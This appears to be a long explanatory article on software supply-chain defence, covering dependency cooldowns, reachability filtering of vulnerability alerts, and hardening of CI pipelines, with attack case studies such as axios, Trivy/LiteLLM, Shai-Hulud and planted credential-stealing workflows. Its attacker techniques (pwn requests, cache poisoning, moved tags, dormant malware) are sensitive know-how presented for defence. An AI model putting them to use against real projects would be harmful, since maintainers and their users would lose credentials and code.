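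Most of these settings are recent. According to Willison (2026), the current wave began in September 2025, when the JavaScript package managers pnpm and Yarn added them. npm followed in February 2026. Willison notes that pip, Python's standard installer, at first accepted only a fixed calendar date and added relative periods such as "seven days" in April. The settings have at least ten different names, and their units vary. Dreizler's instructions for a one-week wait use `7` for npm and `10080` for pnpm, which counts in minutes, so copying the 7 into pnpm would set a cooldown of seven minutes.

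Exceptions to the waiting period need care. Semgrep exempted its internal packages because malware is unlikely there and developers would resent waiting a week for their colleagues' changes. It was also already using a release of one outside package that was less than a week old. A strict cooldown would have downgraded that package, so Semgrep allowed its releases up to a fixed date. Developers may add their own exceptions, for instance to take a release that fixes a known flaw, which leaves them to judge whether that release is safe.

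The tool also needs each release's publication date, which some registries don't record. On PyPI the date can be ambiguous because one release may consist of several files uploaded at different times. Dreizler therefore advises anyone exempting a release by date to use a time after its last file was uploaded. If a tool checked only the first file's date, an attacker with a stolen account could add a malicious file to a version that had long since passed its cooldown. PyPI's limit on adding files to old releases reduces this risk.

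A waiting period set in one project's configuration doesn't apply to packages its developers install outside that project. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that someone who ran `pip install litellm` elsewhere while the malicious version was available would still have got it. Some package managers accept a setting for the whole computer, which helps if every developer's machine and every runner has it.

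### Who waits, and for how long

Dependabot's cooldown was optional for a year before it became the default. Tanaka and colleagues studied who used it during the first ten months, from July 2025 to April 2026. They started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (about 9%) had adopted a cooldown. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026. The axios attack came on the last day of March, so it can explain little of that month's increase.

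For each of the 135 cases, two of the researchers read the commit message and any linked discussion to find out why the project had adopted a cooldown. In 43 cases nobody had given a reason. Security was a motive in 83 of the remaining 92, and six projects mainly wanted fewer proposals from the bot. In 43 cases the project was responding to a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes. The researchers give zizmor, Woodruff's own tool, as an example. Some of these maintainers may have thought hard about cooldowns, but others probably just wanted the warning to go away.

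Almost all the projects kept their settings simple. The researchers counted each package ecosystem in a repository separately, which gave 251 configurations, and 244 of those had a single general delay. The delay was seven days in 157 of them, and the longest was 42 days. Fewer than one in ten configurations had separate delays for major, minor or patch releases. Five exempted particular packages, including cryptographic libraries for which the project wanted patches quickly. No project permanently removed its cooldowns. Three Homebrew repositories removed theirs while investigating why Dependabot had stopped opening proposals, and later restored them.

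Projects that merge automatically have the most to gain from waiting, because nobody reviews a release before it is merged, but there is little sign that they were more likely to adopt cooldowns. A fifth of the adopters had used GitHub's auto-merge on a Dependabot proposal, compared with 13.4% of the others. The difference was just short of statistical significance and disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences between the projects. But their count does not include projects that merge automatically through their own workflows.

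The study did not measure how many poisoned releases the adopters avoided, and the researchers say it doesn't show whether waiting three days or seven is better.

### Who installs it first?

Cal Paterson accepts that most supply-chain attacks come to light within a few days. But Paterson argued in April 2026 that cooldowns work "by free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". People who never configured a cooldown install the release first, get hacked, and so warn everyone else. Paterson thinks cooldowns may be tolerable as a personal habit but are indefensible as an industry standard.

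Paterson would rather have an upload queue. Maintainers would still send releases to the registry, but the registry would wait some days before distributing them. In the meantime, scanners could examine the files, anyone could read a public comparison with the previous version, and volunteers could try the release out. Debian, the Linux distribution, already does something similar, holding packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue would protect everybody, including someone typing `pip install litellm` on a laptop, and no project would have to configure anything.

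It would also make a stolen publishing key less useful to an attacker, because the registry could notify the maintainers of a pending release in time to stop it. In the axios attack, however, the attacker had changed the email address on Saayman's npm account, Kurmi reports, so a notice sent there would have gone to the attacker. A notice to the project's other maintainers could still have worked.

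Woodruff replied that Paterson was wrong about whom waiting projects rely on. They rely on security companies, which scan new releases to win customers and are "financially incentivized to find malware as quickly as possible", as quoted by Brockmeier. Woodruff said that these companies, not the victims, discovered the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. In carlana's forum thread on Paterson's essay, Paterson used this to argue for queues. If scanners can find malware without anyone being hacked, Paterson argued, then the people hacked in the meantime suffered needlessly, and the registry might as well have kept the release from them too.

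That is hard to answer in principle. The record also suggests that detection relies on more than scanning files. StepSecurity, Kurmi's employer, found the axios malware partly because its monitoring tool detected pipelines with the release installed making a network connection they had never made before. One of these pipelines belonged to Backstage, a widely used open-source project, which had isolated the workflow so that a malicious package could do no harm. A registry with a queue could run tests like that itself, or let security companies run them, before releasing a package to everyone.

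Woodruff agrees that a queue would be the more correct design, but there is a practical obstacle. Urgent fixes would need to bypass the queue, so someone at the registry would have to decide which releases were urgent. Woodruff doubts that the Python ecosystem has the people or the organisation for this. Paterson answers that Debian has managed on a small budget for decades and suggests charging companies for a faster review. But Woodruff points out that Debian accepts packages from a limited set of trusted people, while anyone can publish on PyPI. When Brockmeier wrote in April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

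### Backdoors that outlast the wait

XZ is the standard example of an attack that a short cooldown would have missed. Filippo's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes a long campaign to pressure the maintainer into handing over access. The person who gained it could then publish releases as a legitimate maintainer, so there was no stolen password to detect. A user of Debian's testing version found the backdoor five weeks later, while looking into why SSH logins had become slow. A project with a 14-day cooldown would have installed the compromised release three weeks before that discovery.

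Waiting may still have limited the damage. Several people in the discussion of Woodruff's post argued that the slow release schedules of distributions such as Ubuntu amounted to a cooldown of months. That was long enough for the XZ backdoor to be found, but only because somebody ran the new version before the slower distributions shipped it and was curious about a small slowdown. Few web applications could wait that long for every update.

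Attackers can also learn how long their targets wait. insanitybit objects that the ten attacks Woodruff cites took place when most targets updated quickly, so the attackers had no reason to hide for a week. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that attackers could publish code that stays inactive until the usual cooldown has passed, then starts everywhere at once. Scanners could trigger such code early by running packages on machines with a false clock, but the malware could then check the real time over the network.

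Woodruff conceded that the 80–90% figure describes the past, but said that even half of it would have persuaded him. He also argued that attackers already want their code to go unnoticed for as long as possible, and that popular packages are both the most valuable targets and the most closely scrutinized. Waiting is risky for the attacker because every extra day gives a scanner or a suspicious maintainer another chance to find the code before it has stolen anything.

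How much waiting helps depends on the scanners. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* says that scanners such as its own GuardDog find malicious packages only if they have rules for the particular signs an attacker leaves. The axios attacker had evidently studied one such rule, and published a harmless package 18 hours early so that it would not look new. Such an attacker could probably also wait out a week-long cooldown, provided the code was good enough to survive the extra scrutiny.

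## The case for fixing only flaws the program can reach

Advocates of fast merging and advocates of cooldowns disagree about when a project should take a security fix. A third group thinks most projects don't need most fixes, because their code never runs the flawed part of the dependency. In *Turn Dependabot Off* (February 2026), Filippo Valsorda called the bot "a noise machine" and advised Go projects to replace it. Valsorda maintains cryptographic packages for Go and led the language's security team in 2020 and 2021.

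### One line in edwards25519

edwards25519 is a Go library for the arithmetic behind a common type of digital signature. On 17 February, Valsorda released version 1.1.1, which changed one line in a function named `MultiScalarMult`. Before the fix, the function could return a wrong result. In one case it returned a value that compared as equal to every other value, according to the copy of the advisory in Docker's *CVE-2026-26958*.

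The flaw could be serious for a program that relied on `MultiScalarMult`, but almost none do. Most projects have edwards25519 only because a popular MySQL driver depends on it. That driver has 228,000 dependents on GitHub alone, and it doesn't use the function.

Dependabot opened thousands of security updates for a flaw in one function of a Go library, in projects that the flaw did not affect. One alert went to Wycheproof, a collection of tests for cryptographic code. Programs can import parts of a Go library separately, and Wycheproof imports only a part without the flaw. The alert gave the one-line fix a compatibility score of 73%, meaning that about a quarter of the projects that tried it had failures. Since hardly any of those projects call the flawed function, most of the failures probably had other causes.

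The severity ratings were not much help either, because they differed widely. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-fw7p-63qq-7hpr* (2026), rates the flaw 1.7 out of 10, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-26958* (2026) lists it at 6.5. Dependabot also opens security updates for low- and moderate-severity alerts, even though GitHub's *A quieter Dependabot* (2020) announced an end to email notifications for them.

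The advisory stated that people who had the library only through the MySQL driver were not affected, and suggested that anyone who still received an alert switch to a more precise scanner. Dependabot matches package names and version ranges, so this advice did not change who got an alert.

### What the noise costs

Checking an alert properly is slow. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had people with security experience decide whether known flaws affected particular projects, and each of the 75 decisions took about half an hour. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, examined 113 alerts in 16 open-source projects and confirmed nine. At half an hour per alert, a developer would need about 56 hours to find those nine.

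Few developers will do that, so they merge every update as routine or stop looking at the alerts. Valsorda objects to both. A real vulnerability may require a team to update its servers immediately, replace its secrets and warn its users, and Valsorda calls a routine version bump "a woefully insufficient remediation". Maintainers also receive complaints from users whose scanners flag a dependency, even when the flaw doesn't affect the project.

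It is harder to show that noise leaves real flaws unfixed. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which projects with automated update proposals updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, so a noisy bot may be better than none. Valsorda, however, compares the noisy bot with a more precise scanner, and neither Zhou's team nor Shi's tested whether developers who receive fewer alerts fix the real flaws sooner.

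### From a flawed function to a verdict

Suppose notes-api uses lodash, a JavaScript library with hundreds of general-purpose functions, and an advisory reports a flaw in one of them, `template`. Dependabot raises an alert if the lodash version matches the advisory. Reachability analysis also requires the name of the flawed function. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, across notes-api and its dependencies. It then searches the graph for a path to `template` from the program's entry points, where execution can begin.

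If notes-api uses only lodash's `map` function, and `map` never leads to a call to `template`, the search finds no path and the verdict is "unreachable". But if notes-api also sends reminders through a mail package that uses `template` to fill in its messages, the search finds a path from `sendReminder` in notes-api through the mail package to `template`. The verdict is then "reachable", and the path shows the developers where to look.

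Building the call graph without running the program is the difficult part, because a line such as `store.save(note)` runs different code depending on whether `store` is a file or a database. govulncheck, the Go team's scanner, tracks which types of value can reach each such call. According to Go's documentation, this method sometimes reports a path that could never occur but should not miss a real one, with a few exceptions. The main exception is code that chooses which function to call while the program is running.

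Valsorda ran govulncheck on Sunlight, a project that gets edwards25519 through another package and the MySQL driver. The tool scanned 54 libraries and found three known flaws, two of them in parts of a library that Sunlight did not import. It did not report any of the three as vulnerabilities in Sunlight, because Sunlight's code did not appear to call them.

### Two scheduled jobs in place of a bot

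Valsorda would replace Dependabot with two GitHub workflows. The first runs govulncheck every day and whenever someone changes or proposes to change the code. The workflow fails only if the tool finds a path to a flawed function. It doesn't propose an update, because Valsorda wants a person to look at the problem and decide what else to do.

The second workflow runs the project's tests twice, once with the recorded versions of its dependencies and once with the newest ones. For the run with the newest versions, an npm project can use `npm update` in place of `npm ci`. The developers learn within a day if a new release breaks their program, but they adopt new releases on their own schedule. When an urgent fix arrives, they are less likely to have to work through a year of incompatible changes before they can install it.

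This second job downloads new releases without any cooldown. If a malicious release is available for three hours, as axios 1.14.1 was, a daily job has about a one-in-eight chance of running during that time. Valsorda therefore runs the tests in a sandbox without the access GitHub gives every workflow. Malicious code would reach the sandbox but not the product. A project that copied the daily tests without the sandbox could be worse off than one using Dependabot with its default cooldown. The sample workflows also refer to actions by movable tags and fetch the latest govulncheck on every run, so they still run new code from a few publishers automatically.

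GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) recommends the milder remedy of grouping version updates and scheduling them less often, while keeping security updates fast. This reduces routine noise but would not have prevented the edwards25519 proposals, which were security updates.

### How many alerts are unreachable

Most of the alerts that independent researchers have checked were irrelevant to the project that received them. In Zhou and colleagues' study, only nine of 113 alerts were real flaws, so 92% were false. The projects were written in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby, and the researchers chose most of them because they had a typical number of alerts. Checking whether the projects used the flawed functions reduced the list to 42 alerts and kept all nine real ones. In a separate test on 12 Go projects, an automated version of the check reduced 121 alerts to 31.

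Shi and colleagues built their 75 cases from proposals in popular projects that mentioned a known flaw and changed the list of dependencies. A person or bot had therefore already flagged each flaw for fixing, but only 22 affected the project. In 38 cases the project could not reach the flawed code, and in the other 15 something else, such as its configuration, protected it.

Pu, Ying and Gu (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, traced 27 flaws through the npm registry and found that, on average, 68% of the packages that depended on a flawed release, directly or through other packages, could not reach the flaw. The share varied widely between libraries. Only 2.9% of direct dependents called the flawed function in the case of lodash's `template` flaw, compared with more than 70% for two flaws in debug. lodash has hundreds of functions and most projects use only a few, whereas debug does essentially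 one thing. The analysis can miss calls that JavaScript programs assemble as they run, so the true share may be somewhat lower than 68%.

Vendors' figures deserve more caution. GitHub's *From finding to fixing*, which promotes a partnership with the security company Endor Labs, says teams can dismiss "up to 92%" of low-risk alerts. This figure is a best case, and it comes from a company selling the product.

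A cruder filter dismisses alerts for packages that a project uses only during development. *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies* (2018) reports that about a fifth of the vulnerable dependencies in its sample of libraries were never deployed. GitHub also added automatic dismissal of likely false positives to Dependabot and expected it to remove about 15% of npm alerts, according to a company statement quoted in *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025). Development tools still run in the pipeline, however. A flaw in a test tool can't directly harm users of notes-api, but a stranger's proposed change might contain input that triggers the flaw on the runner.

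### Wrong and outdated verdicts

Go's vulnerability database records the flawed function in a form that software can read. Outside Go, the analysis often has no function to search for, because most advisories name it only in their prose, if at all. Developers of major scanning tools told Zhou and colleagues that this missing data was a known bottleneck. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts show vulnerable function calls (Python Beta)* (2022) describes a Python trial in which curators recorded the flawed functions and Dependabot labelled alerts in projects that called them.

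Python also makes call graphs unreliable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, used the code-analysis tool Joern to find supposedly unreachable functions in two Python programs, then ran the programs to see which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 functions marked unreachable ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 did. Joern had also placed five possible security problems in asciinema's unreachable code, and all five were in functions that ran.

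A few missing links in the call graphs caused many of the errors. Sublist3r's main function makes a list of search-engine components and starts each one in turn. Joern couldn't determine which code this would run, so it treated the components as unreachable. In asciinema, restoring four missing links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The researchers studied programs for which Joern's call graph disagreed with one made by hand, so these error rates are not typical of Python. But they show that a reachability verdict can be badly wrong without any sign to the developer.

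govulncheck has trouble too. Of the 30 Go cases in VEX-Bench, seven involved a flaw that really affected the project, and govulncheck reported two of them. It completed only 19 of the 30 scans, because it needs a project that builds successfully, and Shi and colleagues counted an incomplete scan as "not affected". OSV-Scanner, a Google tool, found six of the seven with its own reachability analysis. Seven cases are too few to rank the tools, but a pipeline that reads a failed scan as good news will miss real flaws.

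AI agents did better at the broader question of whether a flaw affects a project. Across all 75 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 88% of the affected projects at an average cost of about $0.60 per case, and GPT-5.5 identified 73% at about $1.08 per case. Newer models have since replaced both.

One improvement is for tools to report "unknown" when they cannot analyse the library containing a flaw. Socket's *Reachability Analysis Changelog* (2026) records that the company's Java analysis began doing this on 19 November. It had previously reported such flaws as "unreachable".

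A correct verdict can also go out of date. If notes-api later adds email reminders, the flaw in `template` may become reachable without any new advisory. A scan that runs on every change should catch this, but a developer who has already dismissed the alert may never look at it again. Configuration changes are harder to notice. *SCARVA* (2026) describes a flaw in the compression library Brotli that the database MongoDB can reach but never triggers in its default configuration. An administrator can switch Brotli on without changing the repository, so no scan starts.

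This analysis does not apply to malware. A call graph would have shown plain-crypto-js, the malicious package in the axios attack, as unreachable because axios never called it, but the harm came from the package's install script.

### Fewer urgent merges

On this view, auto-merge should let a security update skip the cooldown only if the project's code can reach the flaw. There would then be fewer urgent merges, and so fewer chances to take in a poisoned release.

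Advocates of fast merging can argue that there is little reason to filter because an automatic merge takes nobody's time. That doesn't address Valsorda's complaint that a real vulnerability needs a person's attention. However, Valsorda's workflow leaves a reachable flaw open until somebody acts, and attackers exploited LiteLLM within 36 hours. A project could merge the fix automatically and at the same time alert a person, who would decide whether to replace secrets or warn users.

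The filter is much less dangerous if it decides only how soon an update merges. An "unreachable" fix can still merge with the routine updates after the cooldown, so a wrong verdict leaves the project exposed for a few days rather than months. "Unknown" verdicts and failed scans should count as reachable, which will leave many Python and JavaScript updates in the urgent group.

For notes-api, a flaw in how Fastify reads requests would still be urgent, but the fix for lodash's `template` could wait, at least until someone adds the email reminders.

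## The case for limiting what a compromised pipeline can lose

Merging fast, waiting and filtering all determine which releases a project takes and when. Some security engineers assume that a bad release will eventually run in the pipeline, so they focus on limiting what it could steal. The poisoned axios release ran in pipelines at Backstage and OpenAI. Backstage had isolated the workflow and was not harmed, while OpenAI, as a precaution, replaced the certificate that identifies its Mac apps.

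GitHub has moved towards this view. In a March 2026 security roadmap, it conceded that it cannot rely on every maintainer to keep malicious code out (GitHub, 2026). *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) lists the changes the company then made up to July. GitHub treats each attack as a chain of weaknesses with no single fix, and the changes are meant to break the chain at several points.

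### Code that runs before the merge

When Dependabot opens a pull request for a new Fastify release in notes-api, the test workflow installs and runs the release before a person or an auto-merge rule decides whether to merge it. If the release is malicious, the attacker's code may run for several minutes on the runner before anyone reads the diff. If the code sends out a key in that time, the attacker still has the key after the pull request is closed.

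On the runner, the code can read much more than its own files. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes a program, used in a November 2026 campaign, that collects cloud credentials, every GitHub Actions secret and the contents of the runner's memory. Code in one step may therefore be able to read a secret that the workflow gives to any other step of the same job.

GitHub's own runners give each job a separate machine, so the basic precaution is to divide the work by job. The job that installs and tests updates gets a read-only token and no secrets, and a separate job handles publishing and runs only after the merge. The step that enables auto-merge needs permission to change the repository, so it should run in a job that never installs the package. GitHub's example rule for Dependabot can run this way because it only reads the pull request's labels.

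By default, proposals from Dependabot don't receive secrets, and neither do proposals from forks, which are copies of the repository under someone else's account. Proposals from a branch of the repository itself can receive the ordinary secrets. Developers, Renovate and many AI agents work on such branches, so a malicious release might run with credentials if Renovate proposed it but without them if Dependabot did.

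Install scripts gave attackers the earliest opportunity to run code. GitHub called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026), because one install command runs the scripts of every transitive dependency. npm 12 blocks these scripts by default, which is most useful in jobs that install packages without running them. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) warns that the block will break builds whose owners never checked what their packages do during installation. Those owners have to decide which scripts to allow, and anyone who allows them all to get the build working again loses the protection.

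### Strangers' changes in privileged workflows

A change that a stranger proposes from a fork usually triggers a `pull_request` workflow, which has no secrets and a read-only token. Some jobs need more access, such as a test-coverage report that depends on a private package registry (GitHub, 2026). These jobs can use the `pull_request_target` event, which runs the workflow in the context of the project's own main branch. The workflow starts without manual approval and can expose secrets and a token with write permission (The Hacker News, 2026).

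The event does little harm if the workflow runs only the project's own code, for instance to add a label. It becomes dangerous when the workflow fetches the stranger's version and builds it with those privileges. That version includes the manifest, so even a workflow that only installs dependencies lets the stranger choose which packages the runner downloads and which of the project's own scripts it runs. Security specialists call this pattern a "pwn request".

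Hexnode reports that attackers hit PostHog, TanStack, kubernetes-el and the build tool Nx through weaknesses of this kind. Schneider reports that the Nx attack of August 2025 stole SSH keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials from thousands of developers, and that the malware tried to use AI command-line tools on their machines to search for more.

Since December 2025, GitHub has always taken `pull_request_target` workflows from the repository's default branch, according to its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before that, an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch and trigger a vulnerable version of the workflow that the maintainers had already fixed elsewhere.

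In June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard action for fetching a repository's code. By default, it does not fetch code from a fork's pull request in `pull_request_target` workflows or in certain workflows that start after another one finishes. Maintainers who need the old behaviour must add the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

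The change covers only the most common mistake. A workflow can still download the stranger's code with ordinary Git commands, or in response to another event, such as a comment on an issue. Even if a workflow downloads no code, it may insert the title of a stranger's proposal into a shell command, and the runner may then execute part of the title as a command. GitHub warns maintainers about this and advises them not to use `pull_request_target` at all.

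Organisations can now enforce that advice with the rules described in the roadmap, which GitHub has since made generally available. The rules control who may start workflows and which events may start them. An administrator can ban `pull_request_target` across hundreds of repositories without editing any workflows. A trial mode lists the runs that the rules would have stopped, without blocking them, so the administrator can see which useful jobs would break.

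### Caches shared with the release job

Workflows often save downloaded packages and build output in a cache, so later runs don't have to fetch or build them again. In cache poisoning, an attacker uses a job with few privileges to put malicious code in the cache, and a job with more privileges later loads it.

Suppose notes-api has a workflow that responds to strangers' proposals and a release workflow that runs every night. The first has no publishing key, but an attacker who gets code to run in it could save a tampered build tool to the main branch's cache. That night, the release workflow would restore the tool and run it with access to the publishing key. npm may never recheck the hash of a package that was cached after it was installed, and a reviewer would find an unchanged lockfile and no other sign of the attack in the repository.

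Until June 2026, GitHub let every workflow write to the cache. Under the new rule, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a workflow has read-only access to the main branch's cache if someone without write access to the repository can trigger the event that starts it. Some projects lost useful caching as a result and have to fill the cache from a separate workflow that runs when trusted code arrives.

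The new rule depends on who can start a workflow, but a poisoned dependency can get into a workflow that only trusted people can start. If notes-api merges a malicious Fastify release, the tests that follow on the main branch will run it with permission to write to the cache. The release job is safest if it restores nothing from the cache and builds from the lockfile each time, though this makes releases slower. GitHub has also added a `cache-mode` setting that limits cache access for a single workflow or job.

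### Actions with movable tags

Attackers who move an action's tag to malicious code reach every workflow that uses that tag. The Stack's *Secret-printing code, phishing attempts flagged on GitHub* reports that in the March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, the altered action printed the pipeline's credentials into the build log. Public repositories usually have public logs, so the attacker, or anyone else, could read the credentials there without running a server to receive them.

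The defence against a moved tag is to name the exact commit instead. According to Schneider, GitHub's immutable releases feature protected only some of the files in the Trivy attack of March 2026, and the attackers moved tags that it did not cover.

Pinning to commits is recommended, but it takes work and has side effects. A pinned action can still call other actions by movable tags, which the workflow's owner may never see. Pinned workflows also miss automatic fixes. When GitHub extended the safer checkout behaviour to older supported versions, workflows that used a tag such as v4 received it automatically, but those pinned to a commit had to be updated, which delayed the fix for projects with a `pull_request_target` mistake.

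Dependabot can propose newer commits for pinned actions, but GitHub advises maintainers to be suspicious when an outsider proposes one, because a reviewer can't judge the code from a 40-character identifier. The roadmap includes a more complete safeguard, a workflow lockfile that records the commit of every action, including those that other actions call. If the code didn't match the recorded hash, the run would stop before any job started. GitHub aimed to make this generally available in about six months.

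### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP pointed many of the tags of Trivy's GitHub action at malicious code, which pipelines using those tags ran on their next scan. Within two weeks, malicious releases of LiteLLM that collected credentials from whoever installed them appeared on PyPI.

Schneider calls the Trivy attack the suspected root cause of the LiteLLM attack. If that is right, a tool that LiteLLM's maintainers ran to make their project safer let the attackers publish under the project's name. If the maintainers had pinned Trivy's action to a commit, the malicious code would not have run. If it had run in a job without the publishing credential, it could not have leaked that credential. A cooldown would not have protected LiteLLM from the compromised Trivy action, but it would have protected LiteLLM's users from the malicious LiteLLM release.

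Other credentials from the Trivy attack were still in use months later. In September, a campaign called Gheist began using stolen GitHub tokens to steal from repositories. *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced some of these tokens to the March compromise of Trivy and others to infostealers, programs that copy passwords and tokens from people's computers. Some of the Trivy tokens must therefore have worked for about six months, whereas a token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then.

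### Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 automated this kind of theft. It used each victim's publishing credentials to infect the victim's own packages, and people who installed those packages could become the next victims.

Its successors continued to appear in 2026. The Hacker News' *Miasma Malware Targets npm Packages and GitHub Actions in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a June wave in which a related family of malware infected npm packages from LeoPlatform and RStreams, abused GitHub Actions workflows and reached a Go module belonging to the Verana blockchain project. Underhill's *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August a single compromised GitHub account was enough to spread the malware across hundreds of packages.

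How far such a worm spreads depends on how many of the machines it reaches hold a publishing credential. A maintainer who removes the publishing key from the pipeline protects the project's own packages and everyone who depends on them. This defence therefore avoids Paterson's complaint about cooldowns, that they work at the expense of people who don't wait.

### Publishing without a stored key

Ose and Steindler think the most effective single step is to remove long-lived credentials from the pipeline. The usual replacement for publishing credentials is trusted publishing, in which the maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of the workflow's identity, and the registry issues a short-lived credential in return. No stored key is left for a test job to leak or an infostealer to find.

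An attacker who gets code into the trusted workflow can still publish, because the request comes from a workflow the registry accepts. npm's staged publishing is meant to address this by holding a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A developer quoted by InfoQ, who posts as pimterry, explained the benefit of combining trusted workflows with staged publishing: "The workflow never sees any keys that can publish independently." The attacker would have to take over the workflow and also deceive or impersonate a maintainer.

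Staged publishing relies on the maintainer's account, so npm has also tightened account security. It now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. The axios attacker changed the maintainer's email address, which would now trigger the freeze on a high-impact account, but an attacker who knows the rule could leave the address unchanged.

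Critics in a discussion that InfoQ summarises thought a 72-hour freeze was too short for a maintainer who is ill or travelling. One of them, lrvick, had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have let lrvick send code to about 70,000 companies, and lrvick doubted that the freeze would have made any difference. lrvick would prefer authors to sign packages themselves, as Linux distributions have required since the 1990s. Another participant, acdha, replied that a compromised build system would also sign malicious packages. That objection is strong if the signing key is in the pipeline, but weaker if the author keeps it on a separate device.

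The approval step also delays releases. If the maintainers of Fastify finish a security fix at midnight and the only person with the second factor is asleep, every project that depends on Fastify waits until morning for the fix. A project that wants fully automatic releases can't use staged publishing, so it must rely on keeping bad code out of the release workflow.

### Workflows planted with stolen accounts

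Write access to a repository often amounts to access to its secrets. GitHub never displays a stored secret, even to people who can change the code, but anyone who can change a workflow can add a step that reads the secrets and sends them elsewhere. An attacker who has a developer's GitHub token can therefore often steal them without a poisoned package or a badly configured event.

Attackers used this method on a large scale in late 2026. GitGuardian had discovered a first campaign, GhostAction, in September 2025, when it took 3,325 secrets. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) covers its return in 2026. In November a different attacker began the campaign that StepSecurity calls WFX Phantom, for which The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) gives the counts.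 With Mascellino's figures for Gheist, the campaigns compare as follows:

| Campaign | Period | Accounts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction | September 2025 | 327 | 817 repositories |
| GhostAction | 31 August to 30 September 2026 | 373 | 772 public repositories |
| GhostAction | From 7 October 2026 | More than 500 | Tens of thousands of repositories |
| Gheist | From 15 September 2026 | More than 850 | More than 13,500 branches |
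| WFX Phantom | From 10 November 2026 | 4,837 | 61,764 repositories tested; stealer ran in at least 1,806 |

The October attackers added a workflow with a name such as "Security Audit". It sent the repository's secrets to an outside server and searched the entire Git history for keys that developers had committed by mistake and later deleted. The attackers used one account to add it to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. Poireault (2026) notes in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* that some had been inactive for a decade. One belonged to Uber, and the account's owner, who had originally written the project, could still change it.

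In November the attacker first opened a harmless proposal in each repository to test whether the stolen token could write there. The figure of 61,764 counts these tests. The stealer reached fewer projects, and the security company SafeDep found malicious commits in 8,093 public repositories. The attacker had added the stealer to an existing workflow in 7,309 of them and to an npm install hook in 771. The hook would also run on the computer of any developer who installed the project's dependencies. npm 12's block on dependencies' scripts would not have stopped it, because the hook belonged to the project itself.

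The attacker usually reversed the change within a minute and deleted the run along with its log. Often the only trace was a missing number in the sequence of workflow runs.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that the stealer can forge passing status checks to satisfy branch protection rules. An auto-merge rule that relies on those checks could merge an attacker's change that never passed a test. A project can reduce this risk by denying its ordinary jobs permission to write statuses, but that doesn't protect against a token stolen from a developer who has that permission.

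So far there are few signs that the thieves have used these secrets to publish malicious releases. As of October, the security company Socket had found none on PyPI or crates.io. In November, automatic publishing put the stealer in one PHP package and two releases of a Go module, although Go never runs the workflow file that contained it. But stolen credentials can be used months later, as happened with the Trivy tokens.

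### GitHub's approval hold

On 28 July 2026, GitHub began holding workflow runs that it considers potentially malicious. A held run doesn't start until someone with write access approves it while logged in through the website, so a stolen access token isn't enough to approve it (GitHub, 2026).

The hold worked well against Gheist. The attackers created new branches with a workflow that printed the secrets to its log, which they planned to download. Every such run that Wiz examined in public repositories was waiting for approval. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, where the workflows ran to completion. The attackers also copied private code, and within hours someone was using cloud credentials from the same organisations to list the secrets stored in their Amazon accounts.

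It was much less effective against the other two campaigns, whose workflows ran in many public repositories. GitHub didn't explain in its announcement how it recognises a suspicious run. The November attacker mostly edited existing workflows, which may look more like normal maintenance than a new file on a new branch does. But the October workflows were new files and some of them ran too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

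At present a secret usually belongs to a whole repository or organisation. GitHub's roadmap would address this directly with scoped secrets. GitHub would release a credential only to a particular workflow, branch or deployment environment, so a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive it. GitHub set a target of about six months for this as well.

Projects can already do part of this with deployment environments, which hold their own secrets and can require a person's approval before a job uses them. Environment secrets are often the credentials for live systems, and one version of Gheist's tool targeted them. The approval is essential because a separate environment with no approval or branch restriction would not have stopped that version.

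### Stopping stolen data from leaving

Malicious code that reads a secret still has to send it off the runner. GitHub's runners can normally connect to any address on the internet. GitHub is building a firewall that runs outside the runner's virtual machine, so that malicious code can't switch it off even with full control of the machine. According to InfoQ, the version in preview in August 2026 only recorded connections. GitHub's roadmap includes a later version that would block connections to all but approved destinations.

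A list of approved addresses is more useful than a list of known bad ones. The November attacker first sent data to fixed servers, then switched to the messaging service Telegram within two days. Projects that had blocked the published addresses were exposed again. A list that allowed notes-api's test job to reach only GitHub and the npm registry would have stopped both versions of the attack, though someone has to update it whenever the build needs a new service.

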